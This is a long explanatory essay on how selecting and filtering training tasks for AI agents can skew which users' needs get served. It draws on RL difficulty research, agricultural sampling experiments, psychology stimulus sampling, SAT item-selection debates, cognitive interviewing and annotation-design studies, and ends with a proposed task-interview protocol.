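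The shift seems to have affected what the model learned. Ramesh and colleagues kept the batches at the intended proportions and gave extra weight to puzzles on which the model was lagging. Accuracy on the model's worst kind of puzzle was at least six percentage points higher than with DAPO's method, with no loss in average accuracy. The gain reflects both changes, and kinds of puzzle are only a stand-in for groups of users.

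### Difficulty depends on the test

A task's difficulty also depends on which model attempts it and under what limits. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) compares two models on 15,470 problems, grouped by whether the model solved them always, sometimes or never. Switching models changed the category of 32.3% of the problems. In a separate test of one model, raising the maximum response length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. A curator who sets a low limit may therefore discard long tasks that the agent could complete with a higher one.

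Testing each task only a few times also causes errors. An agent with a true pass rate of 5% on a task will fail all eight of eight attempts about two times in three, but all 64 of 64 attempts only about one time in 27. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that the set of problems labelled unlearnable depends heavily on how researchers construct it, and that much of the disagreement appears when they just retest the same model. If one group's tasks cluster at low pass rates, these errors will remove more of that group's usable tasks.

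### When discarded tasks become useful again

A task the agent cannot solve today may become useful later in training. Filtering once, before training, removes that task permanently, whereas a filter applied to each batch can readmit it. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) measured how often a model learns to solve competition mathematics problems it previously could not. They took 147 problems that a small model had failed in all of 64 attempts and kept them in the pool during ordinary GRPO training. After 300 to 400 steps, the model could solve about 24% of them at least once in eight attempts. The figure then levelled off, and after 1,200 steps the model still had no success on more than three quarters of the problems.

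Tasks can also go from solved to unsolved during training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained a model on a fixed set of 1,024 mathematics problems. Over a short stretch of training, about 120 problems went from no success to at least one, and about 116 went from at least one to none. Filtering a few steps earlier or later would therefore have discarded noticeably different problems.

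Unsolved tasks can be worth keeping if developers make them easier at first. Zhu and Han gave their model the opening part of a stronger model's solution. With a quarter of the solution as a hint, the share of the 147 problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 2.2% to 34%. They then trained the model on 128 of these problems, using three schedules for withdrawing the hints. Its average score across nine tests was between 45.2% and 47.3%, depending on the schedule, compared with 44.3% after ordinary training on the full set of 2,000 problems. For a smaller model, two of the three schedules beat ordinary training. The tasks that a difficulty filter removes may therefore be among the most instructive, at least in mathematics and when a stronger model can supply the hints.

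Practice on easier tasks can also help an agent learn a hard one, but only if the easier tasks exercise the skill it lacks. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model to find a route through a network with ten branches, each ten points long. The model never succeeded under any of four training methods, three of which were designed for such cases. When they mixed in an equal number of networks with five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the large ones. Mixing in networks with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to try two branches and then answer. Networks with very short branches did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection. By analogy, practice at moving calendar entries might not prepare an agent to find out who can accompany a patient.

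### Transfer between groups

A skewed mix of tasks skews an agent's competence only to the extent that practice on one group's tasks fails to help with another's. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) notes that GRPO does not adjust for how common a task's domain is, so common domains have a disproportionate influence on training.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, offer a formula that includes transfer. They developed it for models that make predictions from labelled examples, not for agents. In slightly simplified notation, it is

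error for group g ≈ A_g ÷ (n_g)ᵘ + B_g ÷ nᵛ + D_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples from group g and n is the number from all groups. The first term shrinks as the model sees more of the group's own examples, and the second shrinks with more examples of any kind. D_g is the error that no amount of data removes, and the exponents u and v set how fast the returns diminish. If A_g is zero, the group's share of the data makes no difference. If B_g is zero, other groups' examples contribute nothing.

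Suppose a pool holds 10,000 tasks. About 3,000 would be personal errands if the pool matched the requests in the example, but only about 435 would be after the two filters. Let u be one half, and let the last two terms add 10 percentage points to the failure rate. If A_g is 5, filtering raises the failure rate on personal errands from 19% to 34%. If A_g is 0.5, the rate rises only from 11% to 12%. The same skew in the tasks can therefore have a large or a negligible effect on people who need errands done, depending on A_g. These numbers are again invented.

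The formula also implies that the best mix can differ from the mix of requests, because each additional example from a group reduces error by less than the one before. Rolf and colleagues show that when examples are equally valuable across groups, the mix with the lowest average error gives small groups more than their share of the population.

Evidence from image and text classifiers suggests that the size of A_g varies widely. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave partly trained models further training on data containing between 0% and 100% of a given group, with the total amount held constant. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training included none from that source. Alloula and colleagues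 attribute the difference to how distinctly a model represents the groups internally. Neither a group's rarity in the initial data nor poor initial performance on it reliably predicted whether more examples would help. They also found formulas like the one from Rolf and colleagues hard to fit, and small changes in the data changed the results a lot.

The formula assumes that other groups' tasks either help or have no effect, but practice on one kind of task can make an agent worse at another. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that performance in unfamiliar environments dropped as training in a single environment went on. On the other hand, Decugis and colleagues found that performance improved about as much on software tasks absent from training as on those in it. Transfer within one profession may be much stronger than transfer from programming to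 family errands.

### What developers would have to measure

To find out whether a particular pipeline disadvantages a group of users, a developer would need to know:

- the group's share of the needs the agent is meant to serve, weighted by frequency or importance, including needs that people do not yet bring to an agent;
- the acceptance rate for the group's tasks at each step, and which features within the group make acceptance more or less likely;
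- the distribution of pass rates on the group's tasks at several points in training, with enough attempts to distinguish a rare success from none;
- how much success on the group's tasks changes when the developer trains copies of the same model on different mixes of the same total size;
- the finished agent's success rate on a sample of the group's requests that has not been through the filters.

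The acceptance rates are probably the easiest of these to obtain, since a developer only has to keep the rejected tasks and sort a sample of them by need.

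## Experiments on people who pick items by judgement

Acceptance rates broken down by need would show how far a curator's picks depart from what users ask for. In the 1930s, agricultural researchers measured a similar departure by comparing people's choices from rows of wheat with the crop itself. Psychologists and test developers later studied people who choose words, examples and exam questions. None of these people were choosing tasks for AI agents, so each result applies only partly to choosing such tasks.

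### Twelve observers and a row of wheat

Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, tracked the growth of wheat at several sites by measuring a small sample of shoots. W. G. Cochran and D. J. Watson tested whether people could pick that sample by eye. Twelve observers each chose two shoots from a quarter-metre of each row and measured them, trying to represent the whole spread of heights. None of the samples was representative, and all the observers overestimated the average height, according to Rothamsted Research's *Statistical Methods and Results* (1936).

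If each observer had been equally likely to err upwards or downwards, the chance of all twelve erring upwards would have been 1 in 4,096. They evidently shared a bias, perhaps because tall shoots are more noticeable, so averaging their results would not have removed the error. Likewise, when a team curates training tasks, a second engineer's choices offset the first's only where the two have opposite biases.

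A mechanical rule did better than the observers. Rothamsted usually measured the two shoots nearest the ends of each quarter-metre, which appeared to work well enough. The rule isn't strictly random, but it leaves the observer nothing to decide, and a shoot's position presumably has little to do with its height.

Frank Yates, a statistician at the station, had already collected similar cases. *Some examples of biased sampling* (Yates, 1935) describes three samples in which the observers had kept some freedom of choice. All three were seriously biased (Rothamsted Research, *Statistical Methods and Results*, 1935). Some researchers had tried to avoid the problem by telling observers to choose "at random". Yates argued that people cannot do this unless they follow a procedure that makes the choice for them.

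An earlier experiment by Yates and Watson tested how observers count rather than how they choose. Observers from several sites counted the plants and shoots in the same experiment, and their plant counts were biased because it was hard to decide what was a separate plant. Yates and Watson concluded that observers whose measurements are liable to bias should take part in comparative trials, according to Rothamsted Research's *Statistical Methods and Results* (1934). Of the wheat studies, this is probably the closest to a suitability filter, because a curator who has to label a request "realistic" or "ambiguous" is also applying a category with an uncertain boundary. A comparative trial for curators would give several of them the same candidates and compare what they keep.

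The comparison is limited because realism can't be measured the way the height of wheat can. The engineer's job is also harder because an engineer sees only the requests that reached the pool, while the observers could see all the shoots they were choosing from. But an engineer may have spent years talking to users and know about needs that no log contains. The observers were also trying to choose representative shoots, while the staff at Browser Use were looking for suitable, hard tasks. The wheat experiment shows that people can try to represent a population and still fail, but it gives no estimate of how far off curators' choices will be, or in which direction.

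### Quotas that leave the choice to the interviewer

Statisticians took some time to give up selection by judgement. In 1925 the International Institute of Statistics still accepted "purposive selection" as an alternative to random selection. In this method, a researcher picks groups that together resemble the whole. The Institute recommended making the selection at least twice and comparing the results. Yates (1946), in *A Review of Recent Statistical Developments in Sampling and Sampling Surveys*, set a stricter condition for avoiding bias: the selection must be "free from any element of choice on the part of the observer".

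Yates mainly criticised quota sampling, which was popular in opinion polling. The organisers fix how many people they want from each income group, and the interviewers find people to fill each quota. If the interviewers chose at random within each group, the result would be as good as an ordinary stratified sample. But they may prefer houses or districts where answers are easy to get, and nobody can tell from the survey's own results how much this affects them.

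Developers do something similar when they set a share of tasks for each category and then let a curator choose within the category. The curator can still fill a quota for family care with errands that are easy to grade.

Yates thought pollsters kept using quotas, despite their unreliability, mainly because opinion polls were seldom checked for accuracy. Pollsters also cared most about changes over time, and a trend still shows if the bias stays the same from one poll to the next. Similarly, a developer who runs each new model on the same hand-picked tasks can see real improvement on those tasks without knowing how often the model succeeds on users' actual requests.

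### Selecting with some knowledge of the result

Unlike the wheat observers, experimenters in psychology often have a stake in the answer, and they also choose many of their own materials. To test whether some property of words affects how quickly people recognise them, a researcher needs two lists, one with the property and one without, matched on everything else that matters. Many words would usually fit, so the researcher has to pick.

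Kenneth Forster (2000), in *The Potential for Experimenter Bias Effects in Word Recognition Experiments*, tested whether experimenters could tell which of two matched words people would recognise faster. They could, more often than chance. Their experience had evidently given them a feel for differences between the words that the matching did not control for.

This ability can bias a list even if the experimenter never means to use it. Suppose each place in a list has two matched candidates, and people recognise one 40 milliseconds faster than the other. An experimenter who chose blindly would take the faster word half the time. An experimenter who expects the words on this list to be fast may find the faster candidate a slightly better example and take it 60% of the time, which makes the list 4 milliseconds faster on average. If the same person leans equally towards slower words for the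 other list, the lists will differ by 8 milliseconds even though the property has no effect. As with a larger task pool, longer lists would not remove the error. These figures are invented, but researchers often look for small differences in real experiments.

*The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* (Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues, 2019) shows how much such choices can affect a result. The study used recordings of 1,081 short English words played over the babble of six other talkers, and at least 30 people tried to identify each word. The researchers then used the listeners' results to search these words for pairs of 50-word lists that differed in a property, such as how common the words are, but matched on the control variables. Under the same matching rules, they found one pair in which the property seemed to help recognition and another in which it seemed to hurt.

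An honest experimenter does not know the results in advance, so the researchers also had a computer make 5,000 selections without using the results. The table shows how often the selected lists produced a statistically significant difference in recognition.

| Property of the word | Selections with a significant effect | Effect in the full set of words |
|---|---|---|
| How common it is | 72.6% | Yes |
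| How many other words differ from it by one sound | 53.8% | Yes |
| How many of those similar words also resemble each other | 2.1% | None found |

Earlier studies had reported that the property in the last row makes words harder to recognise. Liben-Nowell and colleagues found an effect in only a few selections, and the property made words harder to recognise in 41 of these and easier in 64. The computer's selections also often missed real effects. More than a quarter failed to show that common words are easier to recognise. The researchers recommend larger, more representative sets of words, and statistical methods that do not require splitting the words into high and low groups.

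Matching did not prevent contradictory results, even though it is a stricter control than most task pipelines have. A curator can balance a pool of tasks by topic, length and number of steps, but the tasks may still differ in something nobody listed, such as whether the user knows the right words for what they want.

Forster's experimenters had a hypothesis, whereas an engineer sorting tasks may have no view about which users an agent should serve. But the engineer does have a sense of what current models get wrong, and Browser Use relied on that sense when its staff picked hard tasks. This could bias the selection towards kinds of failure the staff already knew about, though nobody seems to have tested this the way Forster tested word choices. Forster's result also gives a reason to consult experts, because it shows that their predictions contain real information. A developer could ask engineers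 to predict which tasks an agent will fail, record the predictions, and choose the tasks by some other method.

### One example standing for a whole category

A curator who cannot include everything may look for a typical task in each category. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, explain why this is risky. Suppose a man and a woman each ask hundreds of strangers for directions, and the strangers help the man more often. This is good evidence about those two people, but for a question about men and women in general, the sample size is in effect one, no matter how many strangers they ask.

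Their best evidence comes from research on child witnesses. Earlier studies disagreed about whether mock jurors believed children less than adults, more, or equally. Most had used one child and one adult. Wells and two colleagues instead filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven people rate each witness. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, which would explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

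Adding a second example per category helps less than people expect. If two categories don't really differ and a researcher picks two examples from each, both examples from one category will still score above both from the other a third of the time. With four from each, the chance that all four from one category score above all four from the other is about 3% (2 ÷ 70), although smaller misleading differences remain common. For comparison, Prime Intellect's pool of invented tasks averages four to five tasks per domain.

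Comparing a single pair of examples can make a real difference appear reversed, which Wells and Windschitl call a diametrical error. In their illustration, adults are more credible than children on average, but half of each group's range overlaps with the other's. A researcher who draws one child and one adult then has a 10.7% chance of picking a child who is more credible than the adult. Having more jurors rate that pair would only make the wrong result look more certain. A developer who compared one family errand with one programming task could make the same mistake, even after running each a thousand times.

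Choosing a typical example does not solve the problem either. Wells and Windschitl imagine an experiment on whether rock music disturbs learning more than classical music, with the Rolling Stones representing rock and Beethoven representing classical. Both seem typical, but they may be closer to people's ideal of the category than to its average. A researcher can't tell whether an example is average without knowing how the category varies, and finding that out may take as much work as sampling several examples. The task "Move the cardiology appointment and text the carer" may likewise be closer to what someone imagines a family errand to be than to the average one.

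Psychologists often miss the flaw. Wells and Windschitl emailed a description of the directions study to psychology faculty and students and asked them to list anything wrong with it. Half of the descriptions referred to "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", and the others named them as Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. With the general labels, 8% of the faculty who replied mentioned that the study needed more men and women. With the names, 63% of faculty did, as did 46% of graduate students and 8% of undergraduates. Only 48 faculty replied in total, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the two versions is large.

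The wording of a report on an agent could have a similar effect. "The agent can handle family care" sounds like a finding about a whole category, while "The agent moved one cardiology appointment and texted one carer" prompts readers to ask about other appointments and families.

The argument applies most directly to tests that compare how well an agent serves different people. It applies less directly to training, where a single task can teach a skill that transfers widely and nobody has to draw a conclusion about the category from it. Wells and Windschitl also accept that researchers must use judgement. One example may be enough if the examples in a category barely differ, but if they plausibly differ, the researcher should give evidence or an argument that the chosen one is near the middle.

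### Can reviewers spot an unfair question?

Test publishers commonly ask reviewers to read questions and flag any that might disadvantage a group. This is close to asking an engineer to review a task pool and say whose needs it neglects. In *Accuracy of Judgments of WISC-R Item Difficulty for Minority Groups* (1980), Jonathan Sandoval and Mary Miille compared such judgements with children's actual results on the WISC-R, an intelligence test. The judges were Black, Mexican American and white university students. They could not reliably tell which questions were harder for minority children than for white children, and a judge's own ethnic background made no difference to accuracy.

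This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a task pool simply by adding a reviewer from the neglected group. But the judges were students, not experienced reviewers, and they were predicting how hard a question would be for children, which is different from knowing what people need. Someone who looks after a parent may be no better than an engineer at predicting which errands an agent will fail, but they are still much more likely to know which days the parent's carer is off duty.

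### The dispute over SAT questions

If people cannot tell which questions are unfair, a test developer might prefer to choose questions using statistics. But critics of the SAT, the American college admissions test, argued that choosing questions this way had helped preserve a gap between Black and white test takers.

Test developers try out new questions before using them, and commonly check whether people who do well on the whole test are also more likely to get the new question right. A question that strong test takers get wrong as often as weak ones may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, so developers have a good reason to drop it. Jay Rosner, who worked for a foundation linked to the test-preparation company Princeton Review, argued in *On White Preferences* (2003) that this check also tends to reject questions that Black test takers do relatively well on, even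 if nobody looks at race. High scorers on the existing test are disproportionately white, so those questions will tend to correlate less with the total score.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a trial test has 80 questions that depend on skill A and 20 that depend on skill B, and people's levels of the two skills are unrelated. Give each skill a variance of 1 and each question additional random variation with a variance of 3, so that skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in the answers. The correlation between a question and the total score is then

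- for an A question, (80 + 3) ÷ (√4 × √7,100) ≈ 0.49;
- for a B question, (20 + 3) ÷ (√4 × √7,100) ≈ 0.14.

A rule that drops every question whose correlation with the total score is below 0.2 removes all the B questions and none of the A questions. The B questions are just as well written, but there are fewer of them, so the total score mostly measures skill A. A group that is stronger at B loses the part of the test it would have done best on.

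To find unfair questions, test developers compare people from different groups who have the same total score, and look for questions on which they still perform differently. They match people by score because the groups may have had different schooling, so a gap in the percentage who get a question right does not prove that the question is unfair. This method, called differential item functioning, catches some bad questions, but it also takes the total score as its standard. In the example, it would flag the B questions as unfairly favouring the group that is good at B, and would find little wrong with the A questions.

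Roy Freedle, a former researcher at the Educational Testing Service, which developed the SAT, used comparisons of this kind to make a different criticism. In *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias* (2003), Freedle reported that Black test takers did better on hard verbal questions than white test takers with the same total score, and worse on easy ones. Freedle attributed this to easy questions using everyday words, whose meanings vary more between communities, while hard ones use rare words that people mostly learn at school. Freedle proposed an additional score based on the harder questions.

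ETS researchers Neil Dorans and Karin Zeller (2004) replied that Freedle's data were out of date and that his proposed scoring was incorrect and unfair. In *Unfair Treatment?*, Maria Veronica Santelices and Mark Wilson (2010) repeated the analysis with more recent data and changes that addressed some of the technical objections. They again found that verbal questions worked differently for Black and white test takers. This supports part of Freedle's claim, but it doesn't establish the cause or settle Rosner's argument about how developers choose questions. Testing that argument would require building a second test without the correlation rule and seeing whether the gap shrank.

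Rosner's mechanism has a fairly direct counterpart in agent training, the RSI-Dojo filter, which kept only tasks on which a stronger and a weaker model got clearly different scores. A rule like this removes tasks that are broken or scored at random. It also removes any task on which the stronger model has no advantage, and that model's advantages come from what its developers have already trained it to do. If neither model asks which carer the user means, their scores on the task don't differ, so the filter removes it and the agent never practises asking.

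The people who might lose out on the SAT are the ones taking it, so their answers are on record and researchers could argue about them for years with data. When a developer filters training tasks for an agent, the models take the test rather than the users. A rejected errand leaves no score for the person who wanted it done, and neither a correlation with total score nor a comparison between two models can show whether that person has been left out.

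## Expert review and cognitive interviews as ways to test items

A developer who is unsure whether a task matches what users need can ask some users, as survey researchers routinely do with draft questions. In a cognitive interview, a member of the target population answers a draft question and explains how they understood it and reached their answer. Expert review is a cheaper alternative, in which specialists read the draft and predict which questions will cause problems. An engineer who reads candidate tasks and rejects the unclear ones is doing something similar.

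In a survey, the respondent interprets a question the researcher wrote, whereas an agent interprets a request the user wrote. During training, a curator's version of the request replaces the user's words, and a grader replaces the user's judgement of the result. An interview about a task would therefore check whether people would really make that request and whether they would be satisfied with the results the grader accepts.

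### How a cognitive interview works

Scott, Ummer and LeFevre (2021), in *The devil is in the detail*, describe the steps of cognitive interviewing for researchers in global health. Researchers first choose which questions to test, because they rarely have time for all of them. For a 180-question survey of mothers in rural India, Scott and colleagues allowed at least three minutes per question in the interviews, compared with about 30 seconds in the survey. After choosing the questions, researchers recruit people from the population that will answer the survey.

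The interviewer asks each question and records the answer as a survey worker would. The participant may think aloud while answering. The interviewer asks follow-up questions, known as probes, such as what a word means to the participant. Afterwards, the team compares what participants understood with what it intended, rewrites the questions they misunderstood, and tests the new versions in another round.

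Interviewers look for problems at four stages of answering a question: understanding it (comprehension), remembering the relevant facts (recall), combining them into an answer (judgement), and fitting that answer to the available choices (response).

To measure satisfaction in India, the researchers drafted a question about whether a woman would return to the same facility for a future birth. Some women who had been content with their treatment said no because they did not intend to have another child. Others who had been treated badly said yes because they were too poor to go anywhere else. These answers would have looked normal in the survey data, and Scott and colleagues warn that such a mismatch is often impossible to detect afterwards.

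### A questionnaire about stopping medicines

In *Applying cognitive interviewing process to refine an instrument for measuring deprescribing experience*, Omuya, AlMahasis and colleagues (2026) describe refining a questionnaire on how older US military veterans experience deprescribing. Deprescribing is the supervised withdrawal of medicines whose potential harms outweigh their benefits. After a panel of deprescribing experts assessed the draft, the team interviewed 16 veterans in two rounds of eight, for an average of 70 minutes each.

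The first round found 102 problems across the 58 items, about 70% of which involved comprehension. The team revised 34 items, then found 21 problems in a second round with eight different veterans. The share of answers that immediately fitted one of the listed choices rose from 68% to 80%.

There were problems at all four stages. Asked how often "taking your medication" interfered with daily activities, one veteran answered "extremely often", but then explained that the side effects were to blame, not the taking itself. Other veterans gave a usable answer but admitted, when probed, that they could not remember the details. One veteran was hardly worried about physical side effects but was extremely often afraid of mental ones, and had to settle on a single answer. When the interviewer asked whether the veteran or the provider had planned the follow-up, some veterans wanted to say both, which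 was not an option.

The team changed "taking your medication" to "the effect of your medication", which removed the ambiguity by choosing one of the two meanings. But the same veteran had also pointed out that injecting insulin four times a day is itself a burden, and the new wording leaves that out. Tidying a request can likewise remove part of what the person needs.

Better wording probably does not explain the whole fall from 102 problems to 21. The second round had different participants, none of whom answered the old version for comparison. The team also did not check whether participants had ever had a medicine withdrawn, so some items did not apply to them. Still, many of the original problems were obvious once a veteran had explained them, even though experts had approved the items before the interviews.

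### Comparing interviews with expert review

This does not prove that interviews are better than expert review, since a second check of any kind might have found more problems. To compare the two methods, researchers have to apply both to the same questions.

In 1994, Presser and Blair tested survey questions with expert panels, cognitive interviews, conventional trial runs, and behaviour coding, in which analysts count visible signs of trouble in recorded interviews. According to a summary in Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012), *Evaluating Survey Questions*, the expert panels found more problems than the cognitive interviews, gave more consistent results when repeated, and were the most cost-effective method.

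However, the experts on the panels did not conduct the interviews, so the difference might have come from the people rather than the method. In *Questionnaire Pretesting Methods*, Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth (2005) separated the two by having the same researchers use every method. Three researchers at each of three organisations, the US Census Bureau, Westat and Research Triangle Institute, tested 83 questions divided among three questionnaires. Each researcher used informal expert review on one questionnaire, a checklist of 26 possible faults on another, and cognitive interviews with three people on the third.

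The checklist flagged a problem in 98% of cases. Expert review and interviews each flagged about half, but often different cases, and the correlation between their results was only 0.27. The three organisations flagged similar numbers of questions and agreed moderately on which ones, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.38.

A reviewer with a checklist of 26 possible problems can find fault with almost any item. Rothgeb and colleagues suspect that many of the faults were false alarms, and note that a higher threshold, such as six failed checks, might have given very different results. A developer who gives a model a long list of reasons to reject a task runs the same risk, and also has to decide how many of those reasons are enough to reject it.

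The methods also tended to find different kinds of problem. When Rothgeb and colleagues classified the problems found in the 15 worst questions, half of those from interviews concerned content, such as vague terms, compared with 29% of those from expert review. Sentence structure accounted for 22% of the problems experts found but only 4% of those from interviews. This makes sense because an expert can see a clumsy sentence on the page, while a respondent is better placed to notice that a word means something different in their own life. In another comparison summarised by Yan and colleagues, Jansen and Hak interviewed people about an alcohol questionnaire and found more problems than an expert review did, including unexpected ones caused by unusual drinking patterns and local customs.

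### Which method predicts bad answers?

A count of problems does not tell us whether they matter. Yan and colleagues therefore compared the two methods with statistical measures of how well each question worked. They used 15 questions in five sets of three, where each set asked about the same thing in different words. Four experts rated every question, and interviewers tested each one on 15 people. Several thousand people then answered the questions in web surveys, which provided three more measures:

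- Validity is how closely the answers relate to something they ought to relate to. For example, people who report more visits to the doctor should tend to take more prescription drugs.
- Reliability is whether people give the same answer about five weeks later. Yan and colleagues could measure this for only six questions.
- Latent class analysis compares people's answers to all three versions of a question and estimates how often each version puts people in the wrong category. It does this without any record of the truth, so it depends on strong assumptions about how errors arise.

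Questions that experts rated as bad did not consistently cause trouble in interviews, have high error rates or show low validity, so the methods did not all measure the same thing.

| Measures compared | Correlation | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings (higher is worse) and latent class error rates | 0.53 | As expected |
| Problems in interviews and validity | −0.56 | As expected |
| Experts' ratings and problems in interviews | −0.41 | Opposite |
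| Problems in interviews and latent class error rates | −0.57 | Opposite |
| Experts' ratings and validity | 0.33 | Opposite |

Questions that experts rated worse tended to cause fewer problems in interviews, although with only 15 questions this correlation could be due to chance. Yan and colleagues had also deliberately made two of the questions worse. Only the interviews flagged the one that referred vaguely to "other people" instead of neighbours, and no method flagged the other, which was about reading books.

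Yan and colleagues do not consider latent class analysis a substitute for direct measures of validity. On those direct measures, the interviews did better than the experts, but the differences in validity within a set of questions were often tiny. For example, the correlations between the three questions about doctor visits and prescription drugs had absolute values of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42.

A later study, Maitland's (2015) *A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions*, used questions whose answers earlier researchers had checked against records. Expert review alone explained 36% of the variation in accuracy between questions, while interviews alone explained 7%. All the methods tested, including the checklist, together explained 41%. Interviews did much better at predicting problems in an ordinary survey. They were the best predictor of which questions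 people left unanswered, and tied with the checklist as the best predictor of which ones got inadequate answers.

In *How Accurately Do Different Evaluation Methods Predict the Reliability of Survey Questions?* (2016), Maitland and Presser found that five methods, including expert review and interviews, together predicted reliability as well as all seven methods they tested. The other two require a trial survey. In *How do question evaluation methods compare in predicting problems* (2018), they found only partial support for the idea that a method predicts problems better the more directly it observes people answering.

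A developer therefore has reason to use both experts and users, who will probably disagree. By analogy, an engineer may be better at predicting when a grader will give a wrong score, while a user may be better at noticing that the task is not what they would have asked for. Nobody seems to have tested this with agent tasks.

### Small samples, uneven interviewers and false alarms

Researchers often conduct only 5 to 15 cognitive interviews per round. To find out how many problems such small samples miss, Blair, Conrad and colleagues (2006), in *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings*, deliberately added flaws to 60 survey questions and tested them in 90 interviews. The interviews uncovered 210 different problems. The researchers then repeatedly drew smaller sets of interviews from the 90 and counted the problems found in each set.

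| Interviews | Average number of problems found | Share of the 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 22% |
| 15 | 93 | 44% |
| 50 | 169 | 80% |

Small sets of interviews caught a larger share of the problems that experts had judged serious, but still missed some. Most problems had no more than a one-in-four chance of being found in five interviews. The questions were unusually bad, so a decent draft would contain fewer problems, but those that remain may be just as rare and hard to find.

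Choosing people who differ can get more out of a few interviews. Ackermann and Blair (2006), in *Efficient Respondent Selection*, suggest setting quotas for characteristics that are easy to establish when recruiting. Varied recruitment helps only with the differences the team thought of.

Results also depend on who does the testing. Yan and colleagues compared the three interviewers who had done the most interviews. The rates at which these interviewers saw problems in each question had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.33. The experts agreed with one another only slightly more, with a median correlation of 0.36. *Evaluation Procedures for Survey Questions* (Saris, 2012), a comment on the study, contrasts methods that rest on personal judgement with those that rest on statistical models. The results of a judgement-based method may change when the judges do. Interviewing users about tasks would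 not remove the influence of individual judgement, because somebody would still have to decide which of their remarks count as problems.

Some of the problems found in cognitive interviews may be harmless. Conrad and Blair have argued that interviewers raise many false alarms, but Willis and Schechter tested predictions from cognitive interviews in real surveys and found that most held up. Yan and colleagues report both views.

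Even when a problem is real, the revision may not fix it. Rothgeb's team followed its comparison with a telephone survey in which some people got the original questions and others got revised ones. According to the summary in Yan and colleagues, the interviewers thought the revised questions gave respondents less trouble but were harder to administer, and the number of unanswered questions did not fall significantly. Yan and colleagues also summarise a study by DeMaio and Landreth in which three teams each revised the same questionnaire after cognitive interviews. When the researchers tested the new versions, only one had fewer problems than the original. A second round of interviews is therefore essential, and a developer who rewrites a task after talking to users should also check the new version.

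Rewording cannot fix every question. Scott and colleagues wanted to find out whether women in India had been involved in decisions about their health care. The women found the idea unfamiliar and, once the interviewers had explained it, undesirable. In such cases the researchers recommend dropping the question. An agent task can fail for the same reason if its intended users would not want to delegate it.

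### When the labelling form changes the model

The form people use to record their judgements can also affect the result. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 people labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the form, all with the same definitions. One version showed both labels on a single screen. In others, the labels were on separate screens, or people went through all their tweets for one label before starting on the other.

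The share of labels marking a tweet as offensive ranged from 52% to 59% across versions, and the share marking hate speech from 27% to 34%. Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of models on the labels from each version, using BERT, an older language model widely used for sorting text. They tested all the models on labels from every version combined. The layout of the form alone made a small difference to how accurately the models recognised offensive language. Models trained on the single-screen labels were 77% accurate, compared with 79–80% for the others, on a measure that gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets.

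Developers now often use language models for labelling, as Browser Use did for its suitability filter. A later study by an overlapping team, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4. The researchers varied whether a model saw one tweet at a time or six, whether it judged the two labels together, and whether it had to state its confidence. This made 12 designs, and each model labelled every tweet three times under each.

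When the model and design stayed the same, the labels hardly changed between runs, with agreement of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the design changed, agreement fell to 0.76, even though each design was a reasonable choice that a researcher might have made without much thought. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%.

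The results also show why a labelling form should be tested on models as well as people. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about six percentage points, but raised the share that the models called offensive by about three points. Reiter and colleagues did not train models on the new labels, so they do not know how far these differences would carry over into a trained model.

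Deciding whether a task is realistic is arguably as subjective as deciding whether a tweet is offensive. If so, a suitability filter that gives the same verdicts every time may still depend on details such as how many tasks each prompt contains. A developer can check this by running a few hundred candidate tasks through two or three reasonable versions of the prompt and looking at which kinds of task one version accepts and another rejects.

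### A proposed interview for one agent task

The following protocol is a proposal for adapting cognitive interviewing to agent tasks. Nobody is known to have tested it, and the users' answers are invented. The draft task is the tidy version of the appointment request, in which the agent must book the first free slot on Thursday and text the carer.

Before any interviews, the curator writes down in one sentence the need that the task is meant to represent, such as "rearranging a relative's medical appointment so that they can still get there". Saris observes that researchers often write a question without first specifying what they want to measure, so no one can judge whether the question measures it. His example is a team that wanted opinions on income equality but asked whether the government should make sure people get jobs.

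The three participants should be in different situations. All should have recently arranged care for a relative, and none should work for the developer. Variety takes some effort. Binst and Smets (2026), in *The Serendiptionnaire*, deliberately recruited people of different ages, education levels and countries of birth to test a questionnaire about online recommendations, but 16 of their 27 participants still had a master's degree or higher.

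Binst and Smets first observed each participant using a familiar platform, such as TikTok or Spotify, which made the participant's later answers easier to follow. Here, the interviewer would ask each person to show how they last rearranged an appointment, and then to type the request they would have sent to an agent. Both steps have to come before the person sees the draft, or they may copy its wording.

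**Ask four questions about the request.** The interviewer then shows the draft and probes wherever an answer is unclear. The answers might look like this:

| | Daughter in another city who employs a carer | Son who shares the care with his sister | Daughter on night shifts whose mother speaks little English |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you mean by this request? | Find a day when the carer is working | Find a day when one of us can drive her | Find an afternoon when an interpreter is available |
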